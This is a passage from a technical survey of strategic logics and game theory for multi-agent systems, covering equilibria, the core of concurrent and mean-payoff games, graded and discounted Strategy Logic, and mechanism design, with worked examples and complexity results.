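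Since the play must end in a loop, this last search is for a cycle that satisfies the parity conditions and gives every agent a high enough average. The algorithm has a variable for each transition, which counts how many times the cycle uses it. The cycle must enter each state as often as it leaves it, visit the necessary priorities and give each agent a positive total after subtracting that agent's threshold. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can solve them. If the solution consists of several unconnected cycles, the algorithm repeats the search within smaller parts of the graph.

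To find an equilibrium with a given property φ, Gutierrez and colleagues add two players who play matching pennies in the first round. One wants φ to hold or the coins to match, and the other wants φ to hold or the coins to differ. Both are satisfied if φ holds, but if it doesn't, the loser could have won by showing the other side of their coin, so the strategy profile is not an equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies φ.

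Deciding whether a strict ε equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for LTL goals without payoffs, so using payoffs as a tie-breaker does not raise the complexity class. The running time is doubly exponential in the size of the goals and exponential in the number of agents. With parity conditions in place of LTL goals, the problem is in NP. The equilibrium strategies have finite memory, but they remain equilibria even when agents can deviate to strategies with infinite memory.

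The 2020 article leaves open whether the result extends to ordinary equilibria and to equilibrium strategies with infinite memory. With infinite memory, the play may never settle into a repeating cycle, so a search for cycles can miss it.

### Assumptions about rational play in the formula

In rational verification, the preferences are part of the game and the formula only describes a play. Some logics can express assumptions about preferences or rationality in the formula itself, so a single formula can express "if player 2 wants this, then player 1 can achieve that". ATL cannot express the condition about what player 2 wants.

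*Preferences in Game Logics* (van Otterloo, Wooldridge and van der Hoek, 2004) introduces Game Logic with Preferences (GLP), which has an operator [a : φ]ψ. As Bulling and colleagues summarise it, wherever agent a can enforce φ, one deletes all of a's actions that do not lead to enforcing it, then evaluates ψ in the smaller game.

For example, suppose player 1 proposes how to divide two 1-euro coins between itself and player 2. It can propose (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), where the first number is its own share. Player 2 then accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, both get nothing. Under ATL, player 1 cannot guarantee itself even one coin, because player 2 may refuse every offer. If we assume that player 2 wants at least one coin, we can delete its refusals of (1, 1) and (0, 2). Both replies to (2, 0) remain, because player 2 gets nothing either way. In this smaller game, player 1 can guarantee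 itself one coin by proposing (1, 1).

Van Otterloo and colleagues apply GLP to voting and fair division, and they prove that model checking is tractable. Bulling and colleagues point out that GLP covers only finite game trees, that preferences can concern only the final position, and that the logic has a single notion of rationality built in.

Their own logic, ATLP (ATL with plausibility), lets the user choose the notion. A formula can restrict the agents to a set of strategy profiles, such as the Nash equilibria or the Pareto-optimal profiles, and then describe what they can achieve within it. The restriction may also come from other sources, such as observations of how people usually play.

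The choice matters in the coin game. Player 1 has three proposals and player 2 has eight ways of deciding which to accept, so there are 24 strategy profiles. Nine of them are Nash equilibria. In two of these, player 1 demands both coins, player 2 refuses, and player 1 has no better proposal because player 2 would also refuse (1, 1). But if player 1 did propose (1, 1), player 2 would get one coin by accepting and none by refusing.

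A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats, because the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Two profiles remain: one where player 2 accepts everything and player 1 takes both coins, and one where player 2 refuses only (2, 0) and player 1 proposes (1, 1). (Bulling and colleagues print the second with player 2 also refusing (0, 2), which would lose it two coins.) So "player 1 gets at least one coin" holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium but not in every Nash equilibrium.

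ATLP can also define these notions. It borrows an operator (str_a σ)φ from an earlier logic, which means that φ holds if agent a follows strategy σ. In the variant of matching pennies, if σ is "show heads", then (str₁ σ)⟨⟨2⟩⟩F *win2* is true, although ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F *win2* is not. For two agents with goals γ₁ and γ₂, strategies σ₁ and σ₂ form a Nash equilibrium if this formula and its mirror image for agent 2 are both true:

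(str₂ σ₂)(⟨⟨1⟩⟩γ₁ → (str₁ σ₁)⟨⟨⟩⟩γ₁)

In a Nash equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂), if agent 2 follows σ₂ and agent 1 can achieve its goal, then σ₁ achieves it. Placing ⟨⟨⟩⟩G in front of the whole equilibrium condition requires it to hold at every reachable state, which defines subgame perfection.

Jamroga and Bulling, in *Model Checking Rational Play*, prove that model checking a basic version of ATLP is complete for Δ₃ᵖ, which is contained in PSPACE. Bulling and colleagues find that the problem can be PSPACE-complete for the full language. Both results are far below the 2EXPTIME complexity of rational verification with LTL goals, but ATLP is limited to memoryless strategies. Under that limit, the threats in the warehouse would not always be available, because a robot may have to remember who deviated.

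Another route to equilibrium is ATL with strategy contexts, where an inner ability operator does not start afresh: agents keep their strategies until they choose new ones. If ⟨C⟩ stands for "the members of C can choose new strategies, while the others keep theirs, so that", the formula

⟨1, 2⟩(φ ∧ (⟨1⟩γ₁ → γ₁) ∧ (⟨2⟩γ₂ → γ₂))

means that some Nash equilibrium satisfies φ. Each implication means that if an agent could achieve its goal by changing its own strategy, it already achieves it.

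This works when each agent has a single yes-or-no goal. Guelev's 2025 extension of the logic adds a preference operator, so formulas can also express that an agent prefers one kind of play to another. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (2020) presents an earlier logic with such an operator, which also covers alliances that change during a play. ATL's operator fits a permanent coalition with one long-term objective, but two firms may cooperate until they agree on a technical standard and then compete to sell products that use it.

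## Coalitions that can do better: the core

Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one agent could make by acting alone. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)*, use a small example to show how much this can leave out. Two robots start at a central point between a left and a right station. In each round at the centre, each robot chooses a station. If they choose the same one, both go there and then return; otherwise they stay at the centre. Robot 1 earns 1 unit per visit to the left station, and robot 2 earns 1 unit per visit to the right one.

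If robot 1 always chooses left and robot 2 always chooses right, they never leave the centre and earn nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that gives in earns money only for the other robot. If they took turns, each would earn 1 unit every four rounds. Robots that can make binding agreements have no reason to settle for earning nothing. Cooperative game theory studies players who can make such agreements, and its best-known notion of stability is the core.

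### Deviations by a group

A strategy profile is in the core if no coalition has a beneficial deviation. A beneficial deviation is a joint strategy that makes every member of the coalition strictly better off than under the profile, whatever the agents outside the coalition do. Gutierrez and colleagues applied this definition to concurrent games in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*.

The core allows deviations by any number of agents, which makes it harder for a profile to be stable than under Nash equilibrium. But a deviation must succeed against every reply, not just against the others' current strategies, which makes stability easier. A Nash equilibrium can therefore lie outside the core, as the robots' deadlock does, and a profile in the core need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the lamp game where agent 1 wants the lamp to come on and agent 2 wants it to stay dark, no Nash equilibrium exists,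 yet every profile is in the core because one agent always loses and neither can force its goal alone. Since the core rules out no profile in that game, it does not help predict what will happen.

Game theorists call this version the α-core. In the β-core, the deviating coalition may choose its strategy after the others have chosen how to punish it. Strong Nash equilibrium also considers deviations by groups, but with everyone else's strategies held fixed.

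In the robot example, the core consists of the profiles in which the two averages add up to 1/2, the most the robots can earn together. In some of these profiles the robots do not visit both stations infinitely often, although Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues state that they always do. For example, if the robots always go left, robot 1 averages 1/2 and robot 2 earns nothing. Robot 1 cannot do better, and robot 2 cannot earn anything without robot 1's help, so no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

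### A formula for win-or-lose goals

If each agent i has a single temporal goal γᵢ, an agent can become strictly better off only by turning a loss into a win. A coalition therefore has a beneficial deviation exactly when all its members lose under the profile and together they can force all their goals.

ATL\* can express this. Let N be the set of all agents and φ a property of interest. For each set W of agents, one writes

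⟨⟨N⟩⟩(φ ∧ *exactly*(W)) ∧ ⋀ ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩*all*(L)

Here *exactly*(W) means that the goals of the agents in W are true and all other goals are false, and *all*(L) means that every goal of the agents in L is true. The large ∧ joins one condition for each non-empty set L of agents outside W. The first part means that some play satisfies φ and its winners are exactly the agents in W. The second part means that no group of losers can force all its members' goals to be true. Joining the formulas for every W with "or" gives a formula that is true exactly when some profile in the core satisfies φ.

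For example, in the variant of matching pennies from the previous section, both players win a prize if both show heads, only player 2 wins one if both show tails, and nobody wins if the coins differ.

| Winners W | Is there such a play? | Losers who can force their goals | Formula for W, with φ always true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes, both show heads | no losers | true |
| only 1 | no | none | false |
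| only 2 | yes, both show tails | none | true |
| nobody | yes, the coins differ | 1 and 2 together | false |

Player 2 wins in both rows that are true. If φ means that player 2 does not win, no row is true. Player 2 therefore wins in every profile in the core, although no player can force this.

The third row also shows that one indifferent player can block an improvement, because under this definition a deviation must make every member strictly better off. Both players would have a prize if they switched to heads, but player 2 already has one and gains nothing by switching. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues use a similar game to show that profiles in the core need not be Pareto-optimal.

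The formula printed in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* also lets L be the empty set, which would make it false in every game because an empty group trivially achieves all of its goals. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* gives the version with non-empty groups. The formula becomes long when there are many agents, but it contains only one distinct ability test per group, or 1,023 for ten agents.

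The formula cannot test a particular profile because ATL\* has no names for profiles. Testing one requires finding the agents who lose under it and then checking every coalition of those losers. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) expresses this check as a disjunction over these coalitions.

In games with at least two agents and LTL goals, deciding whether a given profile is in the core is 2EXPTIME-complete, and so is deciding whether some or every profile in the core satisfies φ. Checking one proposed deviation is only PSPACE-complete, because once the coalition's strategies are fixed, an algorithm has to look for a single play on which some member loses.

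### Why this core is never empty

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that every game with win-or-lose goals has a profile in the core. The proof starts with any profile. If a coalition of losers can force its members' goals, they switch to a joint strategy that does so. They now win whatever anyone else does, so they have no reason to change again. If another coalition of losers can force its goals, it switches too. It shares no members with the first coalition, so both can follow their strategies at once. Each step secures the goals of at least one more agent, so the process ends after at most one step per agent.

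The published proof relies on the number of losers falling after each step. That number may not fall, because a switch can turn agents whose wins were not secure into losers. But the number of agents with secure goals grows each time, so the theorem still holds.

A coalition that can force a win may still not win. In one of the article's examples, player 1 chooses between "up" and "down" and is content either way. Player 2 wants up, player 3 wants down, and neither has a choice. Players 1 and 3 together can force both their goals. Yet the profile in which player 1 chooses up is in the core, since player 3 can do nothing alone and player 1 gains nothing by helping. In general, if a coalition can force all its members' goals, at least one member wins in every profile in the core.

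### Which replies are credible

A deviation has to succeed against every reply by the other agents, even replies they might never make. Suppose two players each choose a or b once. If both choose a, player 1 wins. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, player 2 wins. If player 1 chooses b, nobody wins. The profile (a, a) is in the core because, if player 2 switches to b, player 1 might also switch to b, and then nobody wins.

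Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a strong core, in which the other agents' replies count only if everyone who won under the original profile still wins. Player 1 has no such reply here, so player 2's deviation succeeds and (a, a) is not in the strong core. This may not be the right test, since once player 2 plays b, player 1 has already lost and gives up nothing by switching. Gutierrez and colleagues present the strong core as one reasonable option among several.

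The strong core is never empty with up to three players, but it can be empty with four, as an example found by computer search shows. The paper expresses the strong core in Strategy Logic, which leads to an algorithm that takes triply exponential time, and conjectures that ATL\* cannot express it.

### An empty core

With mean payoffs, there may be no stable profile. Gutierrez and colleagues give an example in which three players each choose heads or tails. In the starting state every player's payoff is −1, and some combinations of choices keep the game there. The other combinations lead to one of three states, which the game never leaves.

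| Final state | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Pair that can force it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2, with heads and heads |
| blue | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 3, with tails and heads |
| yellow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3, with tails and tails |

If a profile leads to red, players 2 and 3 can force blue, where each gets 1 unit more. If it leads to blue, players 1 and 3 both do better by forcing yellow, and if it leads to yellow, players 1 and 2 both do better by forcing red. If the game stays in the starting state, all three players can gain by moving to any other state. The core is therefore empty.

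The earlier proof fails here because an agent with a secure payoff may still be able to get more, unlike an agent that has achieved a win-or-lose goal. For example, player 2 can secure 1 unit with player 1, but will leave that coalition to get 2 units with player 3.

Gutierrez and colleagues also prove that the core is never empty with one or two players. The two-player result depends on infinite memory. Suppose the two clients from the earlier machine example first decide whether to share the machine. If either refuses, each gets 1 unit per round from then on. If both agree, the machine earns 4 units per round for the client whose site it is at, and moving it between sites still takes a round.

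No finite-memory profile is in the core of this game:

- If a client refuses, both would do better by sharing the machine equally, with long stays.
- If the machine eventually stays at one site forever, the other client would do better by refusing at the start.
- If it keeps changing sites, a finite-memory profile makes it repeat some cycle, and both clients would do better if every stay were twice as long.

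With perfect recall, stays that grow by one round each time give each client exactly 2 units. The clients cannot both get more, and neither can guarantee more than 1 unit alone, so this profile is in the core.

### Describing the core by inequalities

Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues describe the core geometrically. For each coalition, they consider all the combinations of average payoffs that it can guarantee its members. These combinations form a finite number of polyhedra, which are regions defined by linear inequalities. In the three-player game, players 2 and 3 can guarantee any averages with x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 1, where xᵢ is player i's average. They cannot improve on a profile together if it already gives player 2 at least 2 units or player 3 at least 1. Each pair leads to a condition of this kind:

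| Pair | No beneficial deviation if |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | x₃ ≥ 2 or x₁ ≥ 1 |

The red state, with payoffs (2, 1, 0), violates the second condition. Blue violates the third and yellow the first. If the starting state gave every player a payoff of 1 instead of −1, staying there would satisfy all three conditions, so the core would not be empty.

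In general, the core is non-empty exactly when we can pick one inequality from each polyhedron of each coalition and reverse it, so that all the agents together can achieve payoffs satisfying every reversed inequality. The numbers in these inequalities are short, so a non-empty core always contains a profile whose payoffs are short enough for an algorithm to guess.

Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues assume finite memory throughout, but their regions include payoffs that agents can achieve only with infinite memory, such as 2 units for each client. Their characterisation is therefore correct for perfect recall, but with finite memory it can imply that the core is non-empty when the core is empty.

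### How hard the core is to check

The results for mean-payoff games use two more complexity classes. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to NP questions. Σ₃ᵖ is defined the same way, but with instant answers to Σ₂ᵖ questions. PSPACE contains both. The table shows the results that Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues report. In it, "stable" means in the core, except in the last column, where it means a Nash equilibrium.

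| Problem | Core, finite memory | Core, memoryless | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given profile stable? | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | not listed |
| Does a stable profile exist? | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-complete |
| Does some stable profile satisfy an LTL formula? | PSPACE-complete | not listed | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some stable profile satisfy a GR(1) formula? | Σ₃ᵖ-complete | in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-complete |

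The existence problem has three layers. An algorithm guesses the payoffs of a profile, then checks that no coalition has a joint strategy that does better against every reply from the other agents.

Testing whether a given profile is stable is harder than finding out whether a stable one exists, unless the two problems' complexity classes turn out to be equal. It is harder because the test has to work out the profile's payoffs. For example, ten agents might follow machines that repeat after 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 rounds. The machines have only 129 states in total, but their joint behaviour may repeat only after about 6.5 billion rounds. The existence test works with payoffs directly, so it doesn't have to run a profile.

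Checking an LTL formula is much easier here than in games with LTL goals, where it is 2EXPTIME-complete, because the formula only has to be true of one play and no coalition has to force it.

The published procedure for this check is stricter than the definition of the core, because it rejects any play that passes through a state from which some coalition could do better. Suppose two players can enter a room only if both agree, and player 1 then decides who gets a prize. The plan is to enter and give the prize to player 2. Once inside, player 1 could take the prize instead, so the procedure rejects the plan. But under the definition, a deviation must succeed from the start against every reply, and player 2 could refuse to enter, so the plan is in the core. Checking for deviations only at the starting state corrects the procedure without raising its complexity.

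The example also shows that the definition suits agreements that are binding once play begins. Without one, player 2 should worry about what player 1 will do in the room.

### Why fixed thresholds are not enough

The ATL\* formula for the core does not carry over to mean payoffs in ATL\*mp, even though ATL\*mp attaches thresholds for average payoffs to the ability operator. With win-or-lose goals, a group of losers is always tested on whether it can make its goals true, whereas with mean payoffs a coalition has to beat the averages of the profile under test. The outer operator ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ selects this profile, but an inner operator cannot refer to its payoffs, because every threshold in ATL\*mp is a fixed number.

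If the payoffs to beat are known, the test is easy to express. In the three-player game, the formula

⟨⟨2,3 : mp₂ ≥ 2 ∧ mp₃ ≥ 1⟩⟩⊤

is true, so players 2 and 3 can improve on red, where they get 1 and 0. Najib proves that this works for any fixed baseline when strategies have finite memory. A coalition can guarantee each member strictly more than its baseline exactly when some higher fractions exist that it can guarantee as "at least" thresholds.

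The proof again fixes the coalition's strategy and looks at the cycles that remain possible. If every play gives a member more than its baseline, so does the worst cycle, and that cycle's average can be the new threshold. The same strategy can also enforce a temporal goal.

With finite memory, the core is therefore non-empty exactly when there are payoffs x such that

- all the agents together can achieve at least x, and
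- no coalition can guarantee its members any thresholds that are all higher than their payoffs in x.

For any particular numbers, ATL\*mp can express both the joint ability and the claim that a coalition cannot reach certain thresholds. But it cannot express "there are payoffs x" or "any higher thresholds". One could list and test the four possible outcomes of the three-player game, but the two robots at the start of this section can divide their earnings in infinitely many ways.

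This rules out the obvious translation of the ATL\* formula. Najib points out that a quite different ATL\*mp formula might still express the existence of a core profile.

### Naming the profile

In Strategy Logic, a formula can keep hold of the original profile while it considers deviations. Najib suggests adding terms for payoffs. If pay₂(x₁, x₂, x₃) stands for player 2's mean payoff when the three players follow these strategies, the condition that players 2 and 3 have no beneficial deviation is

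⟦y₂⟧⟦y₃⟧⟨⟨z₁⟩⟩(pay₂(z₁, y₂, y₃) ≤ pay₂(x₁, x₂, x₃) ∨ pay₃(z₁, y₂, y₃) ≤ pay₃(x₁, x₂, x₃))

It means that for every joint strategy of players 2 and 3, player 1 has a reply that leaves at least one of those two no better off. Adding similar conditions for the other coalitions and putting ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩⟨⟨x₃⟩⟩ in front would express that the core is non-empty.

*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula of this shape for a version of Strategy Logic in which formulas have values between 0 and 1. The printed formula joins the comparisons with "and", so the reply would have to stop every member of the coalition from gaining. The paper's definition in words only requires the reply to stop one of them, so the formula should use "or". The logic can compare the values of two profiles, but these values are not mean payoffs.

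*Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) extends Strategy Logic so that a temporal formula can refer to several plays at once, step by step. In ordinary Strategy Logic, each temporal formula describes a single play, so a formula can express that one play reaches a goal and another does not, but generally not that one reaches it sooner. The extended logic can express this too, so it can define an equilibrium in which no agent could reach its goal earlier by deviating. Model checking is undecidable for the full logic, though the paper identifies a large decidable part. Even the full logic cannot make the comparison needed here, because its temporal formulas can track only a finite amount of information about two plays, and the difference between their running totals can grow without limit.

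## Measuring how well an objective is met

The formulas of QATL\* and ATL\*mp contain numbers, but each formula is either true or false. If the warehouse robots need an average of at least 1/3 for each production line, an average of 0.33 fails just as an average of 0 does. The alternative is to give the formula a value from 0 (the objective isn't met at all) to 1 (it is fully met).

The value of a formula measures how well a play satisfies it. This value is different from the payoffs that an agent collects during the play, and one can calculate it even in a game without payoffs.

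### Graded Strategy Logic

Bouyer and colleagues introduced SL[F], a graded version of Strategy Logic, in 2019. The full account is by Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviors*. In its models, each atomic proposition has a value between 0 and 1 at each state, such as 0.7 for *charged*. The F in the name has nothing to do with the temporal operator. It stands for a set of functions that combine values, and the user can choose any functions whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The grammar is

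φ ::= p | ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ | (a, x)φ | Eψ | f(φ, …, φ)

ψ ::= φ | X ψ | ψ U ψ | f(ψ, …, ψ)

where f is any of these functions and (a, x) means that agent a follows strategy x. Eψ is the highest value of ψ on the plays that remain possible. Once every agent has a strategy, only one play remains, so the formulas below leave out the E.

| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the lower of the two values, the higher of the two |
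| X ψ | the value of ψ at the next state |
| G ψ, F ψ | the lowest value of ψ from now on, the highest |
| φ U ψ | at each point, take the lower of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value before it; the result is the highest of these |
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ, ⟦x⟧φ | the highest value over all strategies x, the lowest |

If every proposition has the value 0 or 1 and the only functions are "not", "and" and "or", this is ordinary Strategy Logic.

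Other functions can express that some ways of meeting an objective are better than others. One of the examples from 2019 uses a weighted average:

G (*request* → (2/3 · *grant* + 1/3 · X *grant*))

The value is 1 if every request gets an immediate grant that lasts two rounds. It is 2/3 if some grants last only one round, and 1/3 if some arrive a round late. Since G takes the lowest value, the worst-served request determines the result.

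### The value of a formula on a small game

In the main example of Bouyer and colleagues, a drone carries an artefact to a rescue point while an adversary tries to get close to it. Here *dist* is the distance between the drone and the adversary, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *safe* is 1 when the drone is at the rescue point and 0 otherwise. The quality of a flight is the value of *dist* U *safe*, which is the smallest value of *dist* before the drone arrives, or 0 if it never arrives.

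Suppose the distance is 0.9 at the start. The carrier and the adversary each choose the northern or the southern route at the same time, and the carrier reaches the rescue point one step later. The distance on the way depends on both choices:

| | Adversary: north | Adversary: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier: north** | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Carrier: south** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All four numbers are below 0.9, so they are also the values of *dist* U *safe*. The formula

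⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟦y⟧(*carrier*, x)(*adversary*, y)(*dist* U *safe*)

takes the lowest value in each row, 0.2 and 0.4, and then the higher of the two. Its value is 0.4, which the carrier can guarantee by flying south. If the quantifiers are in the opposite order, ⟦y⟧⟨⟨x⟩⟩, the carrier can choose its strategy after learning the adversary's. The formula then takes the highest value in each column, 0.6 and 0.7, and its value is the lower one, 0.6. Advance knowledge of the adversary's plan is therefore worth 0.2 to the carrier.

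These values depend only on the closest approach. A flight that spends one round at distance 0.4 gets the same value as one that spends a hundred rounds there, although the distances would add up to very different totals. Bouyer and colleagues note that SL[F] cannot express mean or discounted-sum payoffs, because a finite formula can add up values from only finitely many steps.

Under this restriction, a formula of length n can take at most vⁿ values if the propositions take v different values, including 0 and 1. Some strategy therefore always achieves the best value exactly. With mean payoffs, finite-memory strategies may only come close to the best value.

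### Comparing two strategy profiles

A Nash equilibrium requires a comparison between what an agent gets now and what it could get by changing its strategy. SL[F] can make this comparison with a function ≼, where α ≼ β is 1 if α is at most β and 0 otherwise. For two agents with graded objectives ψ₁ and ψ₂, the formula is

(1, x₁)(2, x₂)[⟦y⟧((1, y)ψ₁ ≼ ψ₁) ∧ ⟦y⟧((2, y)ψ₂ ≼ ψ₂)]

The left side of each ≼ is the agent's value if it switches to y, and the right side is its value if it doesn't. The formula has the value 1 if x₁ and x₂ form an equilibrium and 0 otherwise. The 2019 version has ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ in place of ⟦y⟧. If that quantifier covers the whole comparison, every profile gets the value 1, because an agent can "switch" to the strategy it already has. The 2023 version corrects this.

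A second formula measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. With diff(α, β) = max(0, α − β), the largest gain that any agent can make by switching is

⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x₁)(2, x₂)[diff((1, y)ψ₁, ψ₁) ∨ diff((2, y)ψ₂, ψ₂)]

Suppose the adversary's objective is ¬(*dist* U *safe*), so that its value is 1 minus the carrier's.

| Carrier | Adversary | Values | Largest gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
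| north | north | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, by the carrier |
| north | south | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, by the adversary |
| south | north | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, by the adversary |
| south | south | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, by the carrier |

The game has no equilibrium, but the third profile comes closest. If each agent faces a penalty of more than 0.2 for switching, neither has a reason to leave it.

### Model checking

The model-checking problem for SL[F] is to decide whether a formula's value lies in a given set, such as the numbers from 0.4 to 1. The algorithm starts from a finite list that includes every value the formula could have. It represents a strategy as a labelling of the infinite tree of the game's histories, where each history's label is the action to take there. Finding the best strategy then means finding the best labelling.

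To evaluate ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ, the algorithm builds two tree automata (finite-state machines that read labelled trees) for each candidate value v. One checks that some labelling gives φ the value v, and the other checks that no labelling gives φ a higher value. If both accept, v is the value of ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ. When the outermost quantifiers maximize over strategies, the algorithm can also extract the best strategies from the automata.

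Preparing the automata for a quantifier can make them exponentially larger, so each level of nesting can add an exponential to the running time. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as a single block. For formulas with at most k nested blocks, model checking is complete for (k + 1)-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials.

| Question | Quantifiers | Blocks | Upper bound |
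|---|---|---|---|
| What can all agents achieve together? | ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩ | 1 | 2-EXPTIME |
| Does a Nash equilibrium exist? | ⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩⟦y⟧ | 2 | 3-EXPTIME |
| Is the core non-empty? | ⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟦y⟧⟨⟨z⟩⟩ | 3 | 4-EXPTIME |

For a fixed formula, model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the game. If each sequence of quantifiers is followed by one strategy for each agent and a single temporal goal, as in the drone formula, model checking is only 2EXPTIME-complete, however often the quantifiers alternate. The equilibrium formula does not have this form, because it compares two plays.

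The method relies on yes-or-no labels, which are enough for strategies that always pick a definite action. Representing strategies that choose at random would require labels with arbitrary values between 0 and 1. Bouyer and colleagues show that model checking is undecidable for the logic of trees with such labels, even if the only extra functions test whether two values are equal and whether one is half the other.

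### Discounting

In SL[F], F *goal* has the same value whether the goal comes true in the next round or after a million rounds. Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel (2023), in *Discounting in Strategy Logic*, add an until operator whose value falls with delay. It uses a discount function d, which never increases and tends to 0, such as d(i) = λⁱ with λ between 0 and 1, or d(i) = 1/(i + 1). If φᵢ and ψᵢ are the values of φ and ψ at step i, counting from 0, the value of φ U_d ψ is the highest, over all i, of

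min(d(i) · ψᵢ, d(0) · φ₀, …, d(i − 1) · φᵢ₋₁)

F_d ψ is the case where φ is always 1, so its value is the highest d(i) · ψᵢ. With d(i) = (1/2)ⁱ, a goal first reached at step 1 gives 0.5, and one first reached at step 3 gives 0.125. For G_d, defined as ¬F_d¬, a later failure lowers the value less. If safety first fails at step 3, G_d *safe* has the value 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

A discounted value also differs from a discounted sum of payoffs. If an agent earns 1 unit at every step from step 1 on, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, but F_d *paid* is 1/2, the same as if the agent had been paid only once, at step 1.

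In one of their examples, Ann and Bob vote on three job candidates, a, b and c, one after another. They hire the first candidate for whom both vote yes. Ann mainly wants b, but would accept anyone at a discount of 1/(i + 1). Bob is in more of a hurry. He wants to hire anyone, with a discount of (1/2)ⁱ. Their objectives are

Ann: F *hired_b* ∨ F_d *hired*, with d(i) = 1/(i + 1)

Bob: F_d *hired*, with d(i) = (1/2)ⁱ

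| Hired | Step | Ann's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| c | 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| nobody | – | 0 | 0 |

If Ann rejects only a and Bob votes yes every time, they hire b. This is an equilibrium, because Ann gets her highest possible value and Bob cannot hire a on his own. There are also worse equilibria, such as both always voting no, where neither can change the result on their own and both get 0.

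The equilibrium formula in *Discounting in Strategy Logic* does not distinguish these profiles from the rest. It is an implication whose left side is the lowest value an agent could get by changing its strategy, and x → y has the value max(1 − x, y). Ann and Bob can each get 0 by always voting no, so the left side is 0 and every profile gets the value 1. The comparison ≼ from SL[F] gives the right condition, but the grammar of the discounting logic doesn't include it, so the results below do not cover formulas that use it.

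Discounting produces infinitely many possible values, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which rules out the method of listing them. Instead, the algorithm checks whether a value reaches a given threshold. Once d(i) has dropped below the threshold, later events cannot help F_d reach it, so the automaton only has to count up to that point. How far it counts depends on the discount function:

| Threshold | Last step that matters, d(i) = (1/2)ⁱ | Last step that matters, d(i) = 1/(i + 1) |
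|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 99 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 999,999 |

With memoryless strategies, model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary Strategy Logic. With perfect recall and exponential discounting (λⁱ), Mittelmann and colleagues give an upper bound of (k + 1)-EXPTIME, where k is the number of quantifier alternations. This bound also matches the one for ordinary Strategy Logic.

### Checking an auction

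Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules, such as those of auctions and elections, so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Designers usually prove by hand that their rules work. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the rules with a model checker instead, using a version of SL[F] that also covers what agents know. Values range from −1 ("false") to 1 so that they can represent losses.

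An auction is a game with one starting state for each combination of the bidders' true valuations. Propositions record each bidder's valuation, what it wins and what it pays. Bidders may not know each other's valuations, so a bidder's strategy must choose the same action in any two states the bidder can't tell apart.

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidder 1's utility can be written as

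u₁ = *won*₁ · *valuation*₁ − *paid*₁

where *won*₁ is 1 if bidder 1 wins and 0 otherwise. Although u₁ is a payoff, the auction has only one round, so there is nothing to add up and the formula can treat u₁ as a value. Let t₁ be the strategy of bidding one's true valuation. With two bidders, the condition that t₁ is always best for bidder 1 is

⟦y₁⟧⟦y₂⟧((1, y₁)(2, y₂) X u₁ ≼ (1, t₁)(2, y₂) X u₁)

The formula means that whatever bidder 2 does, no other strategy y₁ gives bidder 1 more than t₁ does. It should have the value 1 at every starting state.

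Suppose the item is worth 0.6 to bidder 1. The table shows bidder 1's utility.

| Bidder 1 bids | Other bid 0.3 | Other bid 0.5 | Other bid 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Bidder 1's bid affects only whether it wins, not the price. Winning is worthwhile exactly when the other bid is below bidder 1's true valuation, and a truthful bid wins in just those cases, apart from ties, where the utility is 0 either way. An untruthful bid risks losing an auction worth winning, if it is too low, or winning at a loss, if it is too high.

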